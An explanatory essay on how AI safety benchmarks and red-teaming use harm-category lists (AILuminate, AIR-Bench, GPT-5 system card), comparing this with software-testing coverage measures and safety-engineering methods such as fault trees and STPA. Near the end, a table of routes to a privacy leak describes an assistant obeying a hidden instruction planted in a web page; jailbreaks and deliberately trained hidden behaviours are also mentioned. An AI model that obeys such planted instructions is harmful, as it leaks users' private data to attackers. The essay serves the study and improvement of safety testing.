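# Harm-category coverage and the space of possible failures in AI safety testing

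## How harm-category testing works and what is inferred from it

Before releasing a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, a developer usually tests how it responds to harmful requests. One common method is red-teaming, in which people or programs play a hostile user and try to draw out harmful output. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that 66 report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that worked. The other common method is a safety benchmark, a fixed set of prompts with a fixed way of scoring the answers, which lets anyone compare models by running it on each.

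Either way, the testers need some idea of which harms to look for. They usually get it from a harm taxonomy, a list of defined harm categories such as self-harm, privacy violation or violent crime. Of the 76 papers, 53 reuse an existing taxonomy, 4 propose one and 19 use none. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) classed 170 of 210 safety benchmarks (81%) as testing only known risks that the designers had defined beforehand.

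A list of harm categories gives testing a natural stopping point. The tester writes at least a set number of prompts for each category, runs them all, and then stops. This kind of run is a category sweep.

### One sweep from start to finish

AILuminate is a useful example because its makers have documented it unusually well. It comes from MLCommons, a nonprofit that grew out of a project for benchmarking the speed of machine-learning systems. The paper *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes the design of version 1.0.

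Testing begins with a system under test, which MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* defines as a complete, fixed chatbot, covering everything between receiving a prompt and producing a response. That includes any filters around the model and settings such as the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model). If the operator changes any part that affects the result, MLCommons treats the product as a different system, so a grade applies to only one configuration.

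Next comes the list. AILuminate has twelve harm categories, which MLCommons calls hazard categories:

- physical: violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, indiscriminate weapons;
- nonphysical: nonviolent crimes, intellectual property, defamation, hate, privacy;
- contextual, meaning harmful in some products and acceptable in others: sexual content, and specialized advice on elections, money, health or law.

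A written standard defines a violating response for each category. For instance, a response may describe violent crime but may not enable, encourage or endorse it. The rule for specialized advice is much narrower, and advice violates it mainly when it lacks a disclaimer. Annotators are instructed not to check whether the advice is correct, so wrong medical advice can pass if it includes a disclaimer. Ghosh and colleagues list inaccurate medical advice among the hazards that the benchmark does not cover.

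Three suppliers wrote most of the prompts. The English set has 24,000, half for practice and half for the official test, with 1,000 per category in each half. MLCommons keeps the official half secret so that developers cannot train on it. Some prompts imitate naive users, who make harmful requests directly without trying to get around safeguards. These are called baseline prompts. Others imitate knowledgeable users, who add a simple misleading pretext. The prompts do not imitate expert attackers, who according to Ghosh and colleagues would get a "substantially higher unsafe rate".

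The test software then sends each of the 12,000 official prompts separately and records one response to each. Because there is no second turn, the test does not cover harms that build up over a long conversation.

Something now has to decide which of the 12,000 responses are violating. That is the judge, which can be a person or a model. AILuminate uses an ensemble of language models, some of them specially trained for the job on responses that human raters had labelled, three raters to a response. MLCommons tuned the ensemble to let as few violating responses through as possible. The price is a good many false alarms, and Ghosh and colleagues regard judge error as the largest source of uncertainty they have observed. The choice of judge can matter a great deal. When Wan and colleagues gave the same 520 responses from one model to eight judges used in published work, one judge counted 1.9%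 of them as successful attacks and another counted 7.7%. (A human annotator made it 5.0%.)

What remains is arithmetic. The system's score is the percentage of its responses that the judge calls violating:

score = violating responses ÷ all responses × 100%

MLCommons divides this by the score of a reference system, which it builds from the two best-scoring "accessible" models. Accessible models are ones that anyone can download and that have fewer than 15 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The ratio determines every grade except the highest, which has an absolute threshold. The last column below shows what the bands would mean in an official English test if the reference system scored a hypothetical 2%.

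| Grade | Condition | Violating responses out of 12,000, if the reference scores 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | score of 0.1% or less | 12 or fewer |
| Very Good | at most 0.5 times the reference | 13 to 120 |
| Good | between 0.5 and 1.5 times | 121 to 359 |
| Fair | from 1.5 to just under 3 times | 360 to 719 |
| Poor | 3 times or more | 720 or more |

A system could therefore earn a "Good" and still have produced several hundred violating responses. Each category also gets its own grade, based on its own 1,000 prompts. As a simplification, MLCommons counts a violating response against the category of the prompt, even if the prompt was about defamation and the response helped with a crime.

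MLCommons has updated the benchmark since version 1.0, adding French with version 1.1 in February 2025, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities* (2025). The safety benchmark and its written standard are now at version 1.4, which *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) uses as its reference. Version 1.4 keeps the same twelve categories but scores responses differently. Each response gets one mark from 0 to 2 for how far it treats the harmful behaviour as acceptable and another for how much practical help it gives. In most categories, a 2 on either mark makes the response violating.

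MLCommons' *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* require anyone who quotes a grade to name the language, the benchmark and its version, the system, and the date they retrieved the result. They also forbid comparing results across versions or languages. MLCommons explains that a good grade means the system presents as low a risk as the reference models, or a lower one, "within the tested scope", and "not that it is risk free". According to its results page, *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, the tests have only "negative predictive power", meaning that a bad result reveals a problem but a good one shows only that the testers did not find a critical weakness.

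### All the categories of which list?

MLCommons' twelve categories are arguably a common standard. *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety benchmark for Arabic, adopts them and describes them as a reference point for several leading laboratories. It adds that the field still lacks full consensus on how to define safety categories, and that many organisations continue to use their own lists.

These lists differ in length and in how finely they divide harms. Stanford's AIR-Bench benchmark has four broad groups (system and operational risks, content safety risks, societal risks, and legal and rights-related risks), with finer categories such as self-harm underneath. In the *GPT-5 System Card* discussed below, OpenAI reports its tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safeguards, in four rows. One row combines abuse, disinformation and hate, whereas AILuminate has a separate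 category for hate and none for disinformation. Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI divides hate more finely than MLCommons does, scoring threatening hate separately from other hate. Maple and colleagues point to a security leaderboard that covers only weapons of mass harm and offensive hacking. They also note that SORRY-Bench, a widely used test of whether models refuse unsafe requests, SALAD-Bench and JailbreakBench each have their own scheme, so results for a category on one do not carry over to another.

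The choice of harm categories can change which model looks safer. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM AIR Benchmark* (2025) gives AIR-Bench scores for models from late 2025, where 1 is the best possible score. GPT-5 averages 0.93 over the four risk groups and Claude 4.5 Sonnet averages 0.90. GPT-5's lead comes entirely from system and operational risks, where it scores 0.98 and Claude scores 0.81. Without that group, the averages are about 0.91 for GPT-5 and 0.93 for Claude. A tester whose list omitted that group could truthfully report covering every category on the list, but would rank Claude above GPT-5.

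So any figure for coverage needs a list attached to it. The obvious definition is

category coverage = categories tested ÷ categories listed

where "tested" means that the category received at least the set number of prompts. Maple and colleagues' own benchmark shows how much depends on the bottom of that fraction. They left out specialized advice, on the reasonable ground that someone who sets out to break a chatbot's safeguards is not going to be protected by a disclaimer. Measured against AILuminate's list, their category coverage is eleven twelfths, or 92%. Measured against the list they set themselves, it is 100%. The top of the fraction is just as forgiving. Their benchmark starts from 24 prompts in each category where AILuminate's official test has 1,000, and as long as the set number is 24 or lower, a category counts as tested in both.

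### From the list to the ways of failing

People write lists of harms, but what they want to know is when a system will do harm. The failure space of a system is the set of all situations in which it would produce a harmful outcome. A situation includes the latest prompt, the conversation so far, the language, the tools the system can use (such as a web browser or an email account) and the operator's settings. If one of these changes, a request that the system used to refuse might succeed.

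This collection is too large to write out. Ghosh and colleagues describe prompts alone as coming from an "infinite linguistic space", and the conversation history and tools can vary too. An official AILuminate test in English covers 12,000 situations, all text-only and all at the start of a conversation.

People nevertheless move easily from the list to the failure space. Spelled out, the reasoning goes like this:

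1. The testers covered every harm category on the list.
2. They found few violating responses.
3. Therefore they have tested the ways in which the system can fail.

The first two statements are about a list and a set of prompts. The third is about the space of possible failures, so it needs support beyond the first two. It is also weaker than "the system is safe", which hardly any benchmark author would assert. Someone can accept that no test guarantees safety and still believe that testing every category on the list at least checks every part of the failure space.

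The people who publish these tests mostly do not reason this way, though some of their wording makes it easy for others to. In the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), released with the model, OpenAI writes, "We test jailbreak techniques on base prompts across several harm categories". This does not imply that the categories cover every harm, and OpenAI concludes only that the model performs about as well as its predecessor. But the results appear in four rows, one per group of harms, with scores for the main reasoning model between 0.995 and 0.999 out of 1 and no breakdown by technique, so a hurried reader may notice only that the model scored nearly perfectly on each kind of harm.

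OpenAI's handling of another test in the same card counts against the inference. Its recent models had scored nearly perfectly on the standard set of requests for disallowed content. OpenAI judged that the set no longer gave a useful signal, not that all the ways of failing were accounted for. It built a harder set from longer conversations that resemble real use, and one of its earlier models, o4-mini, scored only 0.724 on that set for threatening hate.

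MLCommons both invites the inference and disclaims it. Ghosh and colleagues call AILuminate "the first comprehensive industry-standard benchmark" of its kind. To show how comprehensive it is, MLCommons gives the number of categories and the number of prompts in each, and adds that the prompts "are designed to span the hazards". A quick reader could take this to mean that category coverage measures comprehensiveness. But Ghosh and colleagues also state that "no evaluation system can guarantee safety", and they devote a section to limits, including the absence of expert attackers and long conversations. This is better than usual practice, since Yu and colleagues found that only 72 of their 210 benchmarks (34%) include an explicit statement of which risks they leave out. The concern also has a history at MLCommons. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) traces its origin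 to the version 0.5 benchmark, whose authors had listed ways it could give people a false sense of safety.

The caveats and the grade reach different people. Ghosh and colleagues intend the single overall grade for nontechnical users with a yes-or-no decision to make, such as "Should I release this system?" Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026) reports that several leading models hold a "Very Good" or a "Good", though safety fell for every model tested once the prompts became adversarial. From a "Very Good", a manager can conclude that the system gave at most half as many violating responses as the reference over the twelve categories combined. With the illustrative 2% reference above, that allows 120 violating responses, all of which could fall among the 1,000 prompts of a single category. The separate category grades would show this, but neither they nor the overall grade covers what the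 twelve categories left untested, which also matters in deciding whether to release the system.

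## Requirements coverage, input coverage and fault coverage in software testing

Software testers had to decide how much testing is enough long before chatbots existed. They came up with several measures that all go by the name of coverage and all have the same form. Bartocci, Bloem and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Testing for Specification Coverage*, define it as a ratio:

coverage = test goals that at least one test meets ÷ all test goals on the list

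Category coverage is this ratio with harm categories as the goals, and here too the score depends on the list. Four kinds of list matter:

- Requirements coverage is the share of stated requirements that have at least one test.
- Input coverage is the share of defined classes of input, or of their combinations, that the tests exercise.
- Structural coverage, or code coverage, is the share of the program's parts, such as lines or branches, that run during the tests.
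- Fault coverage is the share of a defined set of faults that the tests would detect. A fault is a defect in the program, and a failure is the wrong behaviour it causes when the program runs.

Zhu, Hall and May explain in *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy* (1997) that a tester can use any of these measures as a score or as a stopping rule. A score becomes a stopping rule when the tester sets a threshold, such as 80% of lines. As they also point out, coverage based on requirements or code does not depend on whether the program's outputs were right, so a program could fail every test and still have 100% coverage.

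A category sweep is a kind of requirements coverage. Each harm category acts as a requirement that the system must not give violating responses in that category, and the sweep tests every requirement. AILuminate sends 1,000 prompts per category, though one would satisfy the definition of requirements coverage. The extra prompts give a much better estimate of how often the prompts elicit violating responses, but they don't add any harm categories to the list.

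### One small program and four scores

Suppose a bank has a program with three requirements. It must block any transfer over 10,000 (R1), allow every other transfer (R2) and log each transfer it blocks (R3). The customer types the amount as text, and the program does this:

```
amount = leading digits of the text
if amount > 10000:
    log the transfer
    block the transfer
else:
    allow the transfer
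```

The first line is faulty. Like JavaScript's parseInt function, it stops reading at the first character that isn't a digit, so "12,000" becomes 12 and the transfer goes through.

A tester tries "12000" and "500". The program blocks and logs the first and allows the second, so both tests pass. Together they cover all three requirements and run every line of the program. They cover only one of two input formats, because neither amount contains a comma.

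To measure fault coverage, the tester makes four copies of the program, each with one deliberate mistake. The first copy is missing the log line, which the test "12000" exposes if the tester checks the log. The second has the comparison reversed, and both tests expose it. The third has ">=" instead of ">", which matters only for a transfer of exactly 10,000. The fourth has a limit of 1,000, which matters only for amounts from 1,001 to 10,000. Neither test uses an amount that would expose the third or fourth mistake, so the tests catch two of the four. Adding the test "10000" catches the other two.

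| Measure | List | "12000" and "500" | With "10000" added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements coverage | 3 requirements | 100% | 100% |
| Code coverage | all lines | 100% | 100% |
| Input coverage | 2 formats | 50% | 50% |
| Fault coverage | 4 seeded faults | 50% | 100% |
| Real fault found? | | no | no |

Fault coverage was 100% even though the real fault was not one of the four. Only input coverage shows a gap in the right place, and only because somebody put commas on the list of inputs. If the list had been "small amounts, large amounts", input coverage would also have been 100%.

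Filling the gap in input coverage might still not expose the fault. Adding the amount "9,500", which has a comma, brings input coverage to 100%, but the program reads it as 9 and allows the transfer, which happens to be correct. The fault appears when an amount has a comma and is also over the limit. Testers therefore often count combinations of classes. Black, Guttman and Okun (2021) describe combinatorial testing in *Guidelines on Minimum Standards for Developer Verification of Software*, written for the US standards agency NIST. The tester divides the inputs into groups and tries every combination of some number of groups. The transfer example has four combinations of format and size, and the original tests cover two. Ten features with three possible values each make 59,049 full combinations but only 405 pairs of values, and one test covers 45 of those pairs, so testers often aim to cover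 only the pairs.

It helps to see where each test stops short. Hossain and Dwyer (2022), in *Oracle-based Test Adequacy Metrics*, set out four conditions for detecting a fault:

1. The faulty code must run.
2. It must put the program into a wrong internal state.
3. The wrong state must reach the output.
4. Something must recognise the output as wrong.

The test "12000" runs the faulty line but gets the right number from it. The test "9,500" gets a wrong number but still leads to the right decision, while "12,000" leads to a wrong decision, which the tester must still notice. Code coverage guarantees only that the faulty line runs. Hossain and Dwyer observe that a set of tests with no checks at all can reach 100% coverage. Software testers call whatever does the checking an oracle, and in a harm test the oracle is the judge.

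### When passing the tests would imply a correct program

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra remarked in 1972 that testing can reveal bugs but can never prove there are none. MLCommons takes much the same view of its own grades. Three years after Dijkstra, Goodenough and Gerhart asked what tests would have to be like for passing them to show that a program has no errors. In *Toward a theory of test data selection* (1975) they proved that suitably structured tests can show this. Their theorem concerns the test criterion, meaning the rule for what counts as enough tests, and it needs the criterion to have two properties. In the wording of Zhu and colleagues, slightly simplified:

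- A criterion is reliable if a program that passes one test set satisfying the criterion passes all such sets.
- A criterion is valid if, for every error in the program, some test set satisfying the criterion can reveal it.

Suppose a program has an error but passes a test set that satisfies a reliable and valid criterion. Because the criterion is valid, the program must fail some other test set that satisfies it. But because the criterion is reliable, a program that passes one such set passes them all. This is a contradiction, so the program has no error.

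Under the criterion "at least one test for every requirement", the transfer program could be tested with "12000" and "500", which it passes, or with "12,000" and "500", which it fails. The criterion is therefore valid, because one of its test sets reveals the fault, but not reliable, because another misses it.

A tester might try to fix this with a stricter criterion that calls for at least one test for every requirement, with all amounts typed without commas. The program now passes every test set that satisfies the criterion, which makes the criterion reliable but also useless, because none of those sets can reveal the fault. A harm benchmark of single prompts has the same weakness, since no choice of prompts will reveal a failure that needs a second turn.

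Weyuker and Ostrand showed in 1980 that, for any given program, a criterion always has at least one of the two properties. Trying every possible input would give a criterion both, but even the bank's text box accepts far too many inputs for that. Howden had already shown in 1976 that no computable criterion has both properties in general, and according to Zhu and colleagues, the field then began looking for practical approximations. Goodenough and Gerhart had warned that running every statement, or even every path through a program, is usually not enough.

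A category sweep has the first property if a different 1,000 prompts about self-harm would have given the same result. It has the second if the rules for writing prompts allow the ones that would expose each failure. Counting categories does not establish either property.

### Why aviation checks the code as well

Testing guidance for aviation software uses code coverage to check requirements coverage. DO-178C, which the standards body RTCA published in 2011, sets out what developers of airborne software should show regulators. Developers should base their tests on the requirements, confirm that every requirement has tests, and then measure how much of the code those tests run.

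A good reason to start from the requirements is that tests based on the code can repeat its errors. Someone who wrote tests by reading the transfer program could see that it allows "12,000" and record that as the expected result. The test would then pass whether or not the requirements allow that input.

But code can contain behaviour that no requirement mentions. Black and colleagues give the example of a program that must handle up to a million items. The programmer decides to store up to 100 items in a fixed table and to request extra memory for anything larger. Nothing in the requirement suggests testing 99, 100 and 101 items, yet the program switches methods there. If the requirements-based tests all use short lists, the code for requesting memory never runs, and the coverage measurement shows that it was missed.

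When DO-178C's second check finds code that did not run, the developers have to find out why. They may have written too few tests for an existing requirement, or left out a requirement that they now need to write and test. The code may serve no purpose, in which case they should remove it. Or it may belong to a feature that this aircraft does not use, in which case they have to show that it cannot run by accident. Suppose the transfer program had an extra branch that let staff accounts ignore the limit. Tests of R1 to R3 on ordinary accounts would pass and requirements coverage would be 100%, but the second check would find that the staff branch never ran.

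The second check is more detailed when a failure could do more harm. For the most critical software, the guidance specifies modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). For a decision such as "over the limit and not a staff account", the tests must show that each of the two conditions can change the outcome by itself.

None of this would find the comma fault. The programmer never wrote code to handle commas, so there is no unrun code to reveal the omission. Checking the code against the requirements reveals things that are in one and missing from the other, but if both overlook something, every coverage percentage can still be 100.

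### Planting faults to test the tests

The four faulty copies of the transfer program are a small case of mutation testing. A tool makes many copies of a program with one small change in each, such as a different comparison or a missing line. Each copy is a mutant. The tool runs the tests on every mutant, and a mutant counts as detected if at least one test gives a different result from the original:

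mutation score = mutants detected ÷ (mutants made − equivalent mutants)

An equivalent mutant behaves exactly like the original program, so no test can detect it. For example, if amounts are whole numbers, changing "> 10000" to ">= 10001" produces an equivalent mutant. No program can identify all equivalent mutants, so people have to sort them out by hand or make an assumption about them. Mutation testing can also take a lot of computing time, since the tests may have to run again for every mutant.

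Mutation testing is more demanding than code coverage because a test has to meet all four of Hossain and Dwyer's conditions to detect a mutant. Even mature software can have tests that miss many mutants. In *Assessing Exception Handling Testing Practices in Open-Source Libraries*, Lima, Rocha and colleagues (2021) made 12,331 mutants of 27 long-lived Java libraries by changing the error-handling code. The libraries' own tests detected 68% of them.

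Fault seeding is the more general practice of planting faults and seeing which ones testers find. Researchers now do something similar with language models by training hidden behaviours into them. Fault seeding can be used to estimate how many real faults there are, on the assumption that planted faults are about as hard to find as real ones. If testers find half of the planted faults, they have probably found about half of the real ones too. This method can give the wrong answer. In the transfer program, the first two tests find two of the four planted faults and no real ones, so the estimate is zero real faults. Inozemtseva and Holmes note in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (2014) that earlier work found hand-planted faults harder to detect than real ones.

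Chip makers have a more systematic list of faults, which software can generate from the circuit diagram. In their classic model, a manufacturing defect leaves one wire in the circuit stuck at 0 or 1. An AND gate, which outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1, has three wires and therefore six possible stuck-at faults. Three pairs of inputs (1 and 1, 0 and 1, 1 and 0) are enough to expose all six, for a fault coverage of 100%. But the list leaves out other kinds of fault, such as a gate that gives the right answer too slowly. The tests also miss design errors, such as the wrong choice of gate, because they compare each chip with the design.

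### Whether coverage predicts fault detection

Coverage could still be a rough guide. Test sets with high coverage may find more faults in practice, even if nobody can prove that they must.

Inozemtseva and Holmes tested this for code coverage on five large Java programs, the largest with 724,000 lines of code. They took the tests that each program's developers had written and drew 31,000 random subsets, 1,000 at each of several sizes from 3 to 3,000 tests. They measured each subset's code coverage and the share of mutants it detected.

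Across test sets of different sizes, the rank correlation between coverage and fault detection was between 0.79 and 0.95 (1 means that the rankings agree perfectly, 0 that they are unrelated). But a larger test set will usually run more code and detect more mutants simply because it contains more tests. When Inozemtseva and Holmes compared only subsets of the same size, the correlation was typically low to moderate. For the date library Joda Time, it dropped from at least 0.80 to roughly zero. For Apache POI, it dropped from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85, depending on the size. Stricter forms of code coverage predicted fault detection hardly any better than line coverage.

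They concluded that low coverage is a useful warning but high coverage does not show that tests are effective. They also suggested that aviation's MC/DC requirement may add cost without adding quality. I think this suggestion goes beyond their evidence, because they tested random subsets of ordinary tests, which rarely came near full coverage. Aviation developers write tests from the requirements first, then look at the code those tests didn't run to find what they missed.

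Gopinath and colleagues reported conflicting results at the same 2014 conference. Across 250 Java projects, they found that line coverage correlated strongly with mutant detection, and that the size of the test set added nothing to the prediction. Gopinath and Holmes later worked on the disagreement together in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (Chen, Gopinath and colleagues, 2020). The paper argues that comparing random test sets of a fixed size is misleading, because developers do not aim to write a fixed number of random tests. Coverage and size are also so closely linked that holding size fixed leaves coverage little room to vary, which is bound to weaken the correlation.

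Chen and colleagues also object to studies that measure whether a test set found one particular fault, because a yes-or-no outcome limits how high the ordinary correlation coefficient can go. The maximum is about 0.8 when half the test sets find the fault and 0.58 when 90% do, so a perfect relationship can look moderate. This matters less for Inozemtseva and Holmes, who used a rank correlation and counted thousands of mutants.

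Chen and colleagues then ran a different experiment, on 231 real faults from Java programs. They picked tests at random, kept only those that increased code coverage, and compared the result with purely random test sets of equal size. They did the same with mutants in place of code coverage. Both methods found more faults than random selection. Code coverage did at least as well as mutants until there was no more code to cover, after which mutants could still be used to pick useful tests. But when they cut a fault-detecting test set down to a smaller one with the same code coverage, the smaller set often missed the fault.

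The two results are reasonably consistent. Coverage helps a tester choose what to test next, but it is much less useful for deciding when to stop. In similar advice from NIST, Black and colleagues recommend covering at least 80% of statements but warn that very high code coverage "guarantees little".

The most recent evidence comes from Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026). In *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, they had five language models write 233,300 Python programs, of which 73,785 were faulty. They set aside the easily exposed faults and kept the hardest to expose for each model and task, 6,066 in all. They then assembled sets of model-written tests that matched the coverage of the full test pool.

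| Tests chosen to maximise | Faults triggered, on average |
|---|---|
| Statement coverage | 32.9% |
| Branch coverage | 38.9% |
| Mutation score | 32.2% |

Triggering a fault means making the faulty program behave differently from a correct one. The tests detected only about 1–2% of the faults, because their expected results were usually wrong or too weak. Hamidi and colleagues cite earlier evidence that a model shown faulty code tends to treat the code's behavior as correct, a mistake that aviation avoids by starting from requirements. When they had a model write the expected results from the task description alone, the best detection rate for any combination of model and benchmark was still only 28.6%.

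These figures are for deliberately difficult faults, so they do not measure the share of all faults that such tests would miss. Most of the models were also small, such as GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. The difference between triggering a fault and detecting it still applies to harm testing, where a test can draw out a harmful response that the judge wrongly marks as safe.

### Where the comparison with language models strains

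These studies all measured code coverage or mutation scores, not requirements coverage, which a category sweep most resembles. They therefore cannot show how well category coverage predicts anything. Black and colleagues list machine-learning code among the kinds of software that need specialised testing, but their guidelines do not cover that testing.

A language model's code has no separate branches for behaviours such as refusing and complying. The model's behaviour depends on its parameters, and the program carries out much the same arithmetic on every prompt, so a single question about the weather might run nearly every line. The check that aviation relies on to find behaviour missing from the requirements therefore has no real counterpart here. If training has given a model a harmful habit that nobody thought to list, looking for unrun code won't reveal it.

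Language models also usually choose their words partly at random. *Chapter 4* of the software engineering guide SWEBOK notes that the input alone may not be enough to specify a test for a complex, nondeterministic system. The transfer program will treat "12000" the same way every time, but a chatbot that gives a harmful answer to some prompt in 1% of runs will pass a single test of that prompt 99% of the time. A tester would need to run the prompt 299 times for a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once. Goodenough and Gerhart's reliability condition can therefore fail even when the prompts stay the same. Randomness also complicates mutation testing, because a different output no longer proves that the program is different.

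Finally, the requirements are vague. Whether the bank's program blocked a transfer is a fact that testers can check, but deciding whether a response encourages violent crime takes judgement, and the judges that Wan and colleagues compared gave quite different counts for the same responses. So two testers can agree that they have covered a category and still disagree about whether the system failed in it.

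## Harms as outcomes and the causes a harm list leaves out

If judges never made mistakes and everyone agreed which responses were violating, each harm category would be a precise requirement, but still a negative one that specifies only what the system must not produce. The bank program's requirement to log every blocked transfer applies in a specific situation, so a tester knows to trigger a block and check the log. "Do not disclose private data" applies in every situation, which leaves the tester with no indication of where to look for a violation. Under requirements coverage, a single test is enough to cover either requirement.

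### Bad outputs and the situations that lead to them

Some notation makes the gap easier to see. Let X be the set of all situations. Let f be the system, so that f(x) is its output in situation x. The output can vary from run to run, and if the system can use tools, it includes actions such as sending an email. For each harm category i, let Bᵢ be the set of outputs that count as that harm. Then

Fᵢ = all situations x in X where the probability that f(x) falls in Bᵢ is at least t

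where t is a threshold that the tester picks, such as 1%. The failure space is all the Fᵢ put together, plus the corresponding sets for any harms missing from the list.

People who write a harm taxonomy define the Bᵢ, and they can do this without seeing the system. MLCommons, for example, uses the same twelve definitions for every chatbot it tests. Fᵢ also depends on f. In the bank program, suppose B is "allows a transfer of over 10,000". F then contains "12,000" and every other amount over the limit that has commas between the thousands, but not "12000". Nobody could work that out from the requirement. If the programmer corrects the faulty line, B stays the same but F becomes empty.

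A list of the Bᵢ therefore doesn't determine the size or shape of each Fᵢ, or how many separate pieces it has. (Counting pieces requires deciding which situations are neighbours, for instance prompts that differ by one word.) With the same written definition of the harm, Fᵢ could be one large region of bluntly worded requests or a thousand small regions scattered across different languages and conversation histories.

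A list of harmful outcomes can be used to judge a response whatever caused it, because a privacy leak is a leak however it came about. Maple and colleagues explain that AILuminate mainly assesses the safety of the response, regardless of what the user intended or how the user elicited it. But a judge can only assess responses that the test has produced, so a harm list doesn't ensure that the test covers every cause. A harm list helps with the last of Hossain and Dwyer's four conditions for detecting a fault, which is recognising a wrong output. The other three depend on which situations the tester tries.

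Testers usually choose prompts by harm too, and label each one with the harm it requests. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) points this out for HarmBench, which tests whether models refuse harmful requests, and AgentHarm, which gives malicious tasks to agents (models that act through tools). In both benchmarks, the harm lies in the intent of the task. Such prompts sample only the part of Fᵢ where somebody asks for harm i, and leave out harm that nobody requested.

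*X-AgentRed* (2026), a method for testing personal agents, labels harm by what the agent did, including unauthorised actions and changes to data that the user never intended. Itseparately labels the factor that led to the harm, but its sampling balances the harms without setting quotas for the factors.

### How safety engineers keep outcome and cause apart

Safety engineers had separate words for harms and their causes long before chatbots. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), better known as Guide 51, advises people who write safety standards. It defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and a hazardous situation is one that exposes people, property or the environment to a hazard. With a frayed lamp cord, the harm is an electric shock, the hazard is the bare live wire, and the hazardous situation is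 a child playing next to it.

ISO/IEC calls for a risk assessment to identify the likely users, the intended use and the reasonably foreseeable misuse. The assessment should then identify each hazard, along with the foreseeable situations and events around it, at every stage from installation to disposal. Writing down only "electric shock" would leave most of this work undone.

AI testers use the words more loosely. Maple and colleagues define a hazard as "a potential source or category of harm", which doesn't distinguish what causes a harm from the type of harm. Their hazard categories classify what might happen without specifying the circumstances.

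Computer engineers make a similar distinction. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004) describe a chain from fault to error to failure. An error is a wrong internal state, and a fault can be anything that causes one, including things other than a defect in the program. The bank program's fault lies dormant until someone types a comma. Typing "9,500" causes only an error, while "12,000" also leads to a failure.

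In the same scheme, an attack is a malicious external fault, which can do damage only if the system already has an internal vulnerability. A failure can also come from an inadequate specification. Avižienis and colleagues add that most development faults remaining in large, complex software are "elusive". They show up only under rare combinations of internal state and outside requests, which can be very hard to reproduce. For a language model, that would mean an Fᵢ made of small, scattered pieces.

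Fault trees were a popular tool in American aerospace and missile work by the mid-1960s. The analyst starts from one unwanted outcome, the top event, and works backwards to its causes. An OR gate joins causes that are each enough alone, and an AND gate joins causes that must all occur. Suppose two pumps, either of which is enough, send water to a reactor through a single valve:

no water = valve stuck shut OR (pump 1 fails AND pump 2 fails)

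The top event, "no water", has two minimal cut sets, which are the smallest sets of causes that produce it. One contains only the valve and the other contains both pumps. The label "no water" doesn't identify either set, and an engineer could test the pumps for a year without learning anything about the valve.

Even trained people find it hard to trace an outcome back to its causes. In a common classroom exercise, students build a fault tree whose top event is the rupture of a pressure tank. The tree has five minimal cut sets, but the failure of one relay accounts for about 86% of the probability of rupture. The students' most common mistake is to jump straight from the rupture to the pressure switch, which leads them to miss the relay.

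Serious outcomes can also have minor causes. Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues (2002), in *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications*, written for NASA, warn about disasters that arise when several common and nearly harmless events coincide. They consider these disasters often worse for safety than rare single mishaps. Fault trees also leave out some causes, though, because analysts include only those they find credible.

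Accidents can also happen when every part works as designed. Nancy Leveson's System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) covers these as well, by treating safety as a matter of control. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, set out four steps:

1. List the losses to prevent, such as loss of life or loss of sensitive information, and the hazards (states of the whole system) that could lead to them.
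2. Model which people and components control which others.
3. Find the unsafe control actions. An automatic braking system, for example, could brake during takeoff, or fail to brake on landing.
4. Write loss scenarios, which explain how each unsafe action could come about, or how a safe command could go wrong on the way.

Besides broken parts, the causes in these scenarios can include flawed assumptions, missing design requirements and interactions between systems (Thomas, 2020, *STPA Introduction*).

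Leveson and Thomas turn each hazard into a safety constraint by inverting it, so "aircraft come too close together" becomes "aircraft must keep a minimum distance". Harm categories become requirements in the same way. Leveson and Thomas also say that a loss should not name a specific cause, such as human error or brake failure, and warn that naming detailed causes while still listing hazards makes it easy to overlook less obvious ones. By this standard, a harm taxonomy without causes is a good list of losses. But in STPA the test cases can come from the scenarios in step 4, whereas a category sweep goes directly from the list of losses to the tests.

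STPA also shows that the notation above is slightly too simple. Braking is necessary on landing and dangerous during takeoff, so analysts have to state the context that makes an action unsafe. Similarly, emailing a salary list may be fine if the recipient is the payroll office and a leak if the recipient is a customer. For harms like this, Bᵢ has to be a set of situation-output pairs.

### Four routes to one privacy leak

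One possible harm from an assistant that can browse the web and access its user's email and files is disclosure of private data, in which someone receives personal information they have no right to see. This could happen in at least four ways. In fault-tree terms, the rows of this table are joined by OR, and the causes within a row by AND.

| Route | Who asks for the disclosure? | Causes that together produce it |
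|---|---|---|
| Direct request | The user | The assistant has the data, and it complies when it should refuse |
| Hidden instruction | Whoever planted the instruction in a web page | The assistant reads the page, obeys it, and can reach both the data and a way to send it |
| Memorised training text | Possibly nobody | The training text contained the data, the model can reproduce it, and a prompt happens to bring it out |
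| Misdirected file | Nobody | The assistant picks the wrong recipient or folder, and nobody catches the mistake in time |

A direct request is the simplest to test. The tester asks for a private person's home address and checks whether the assistant refuses.

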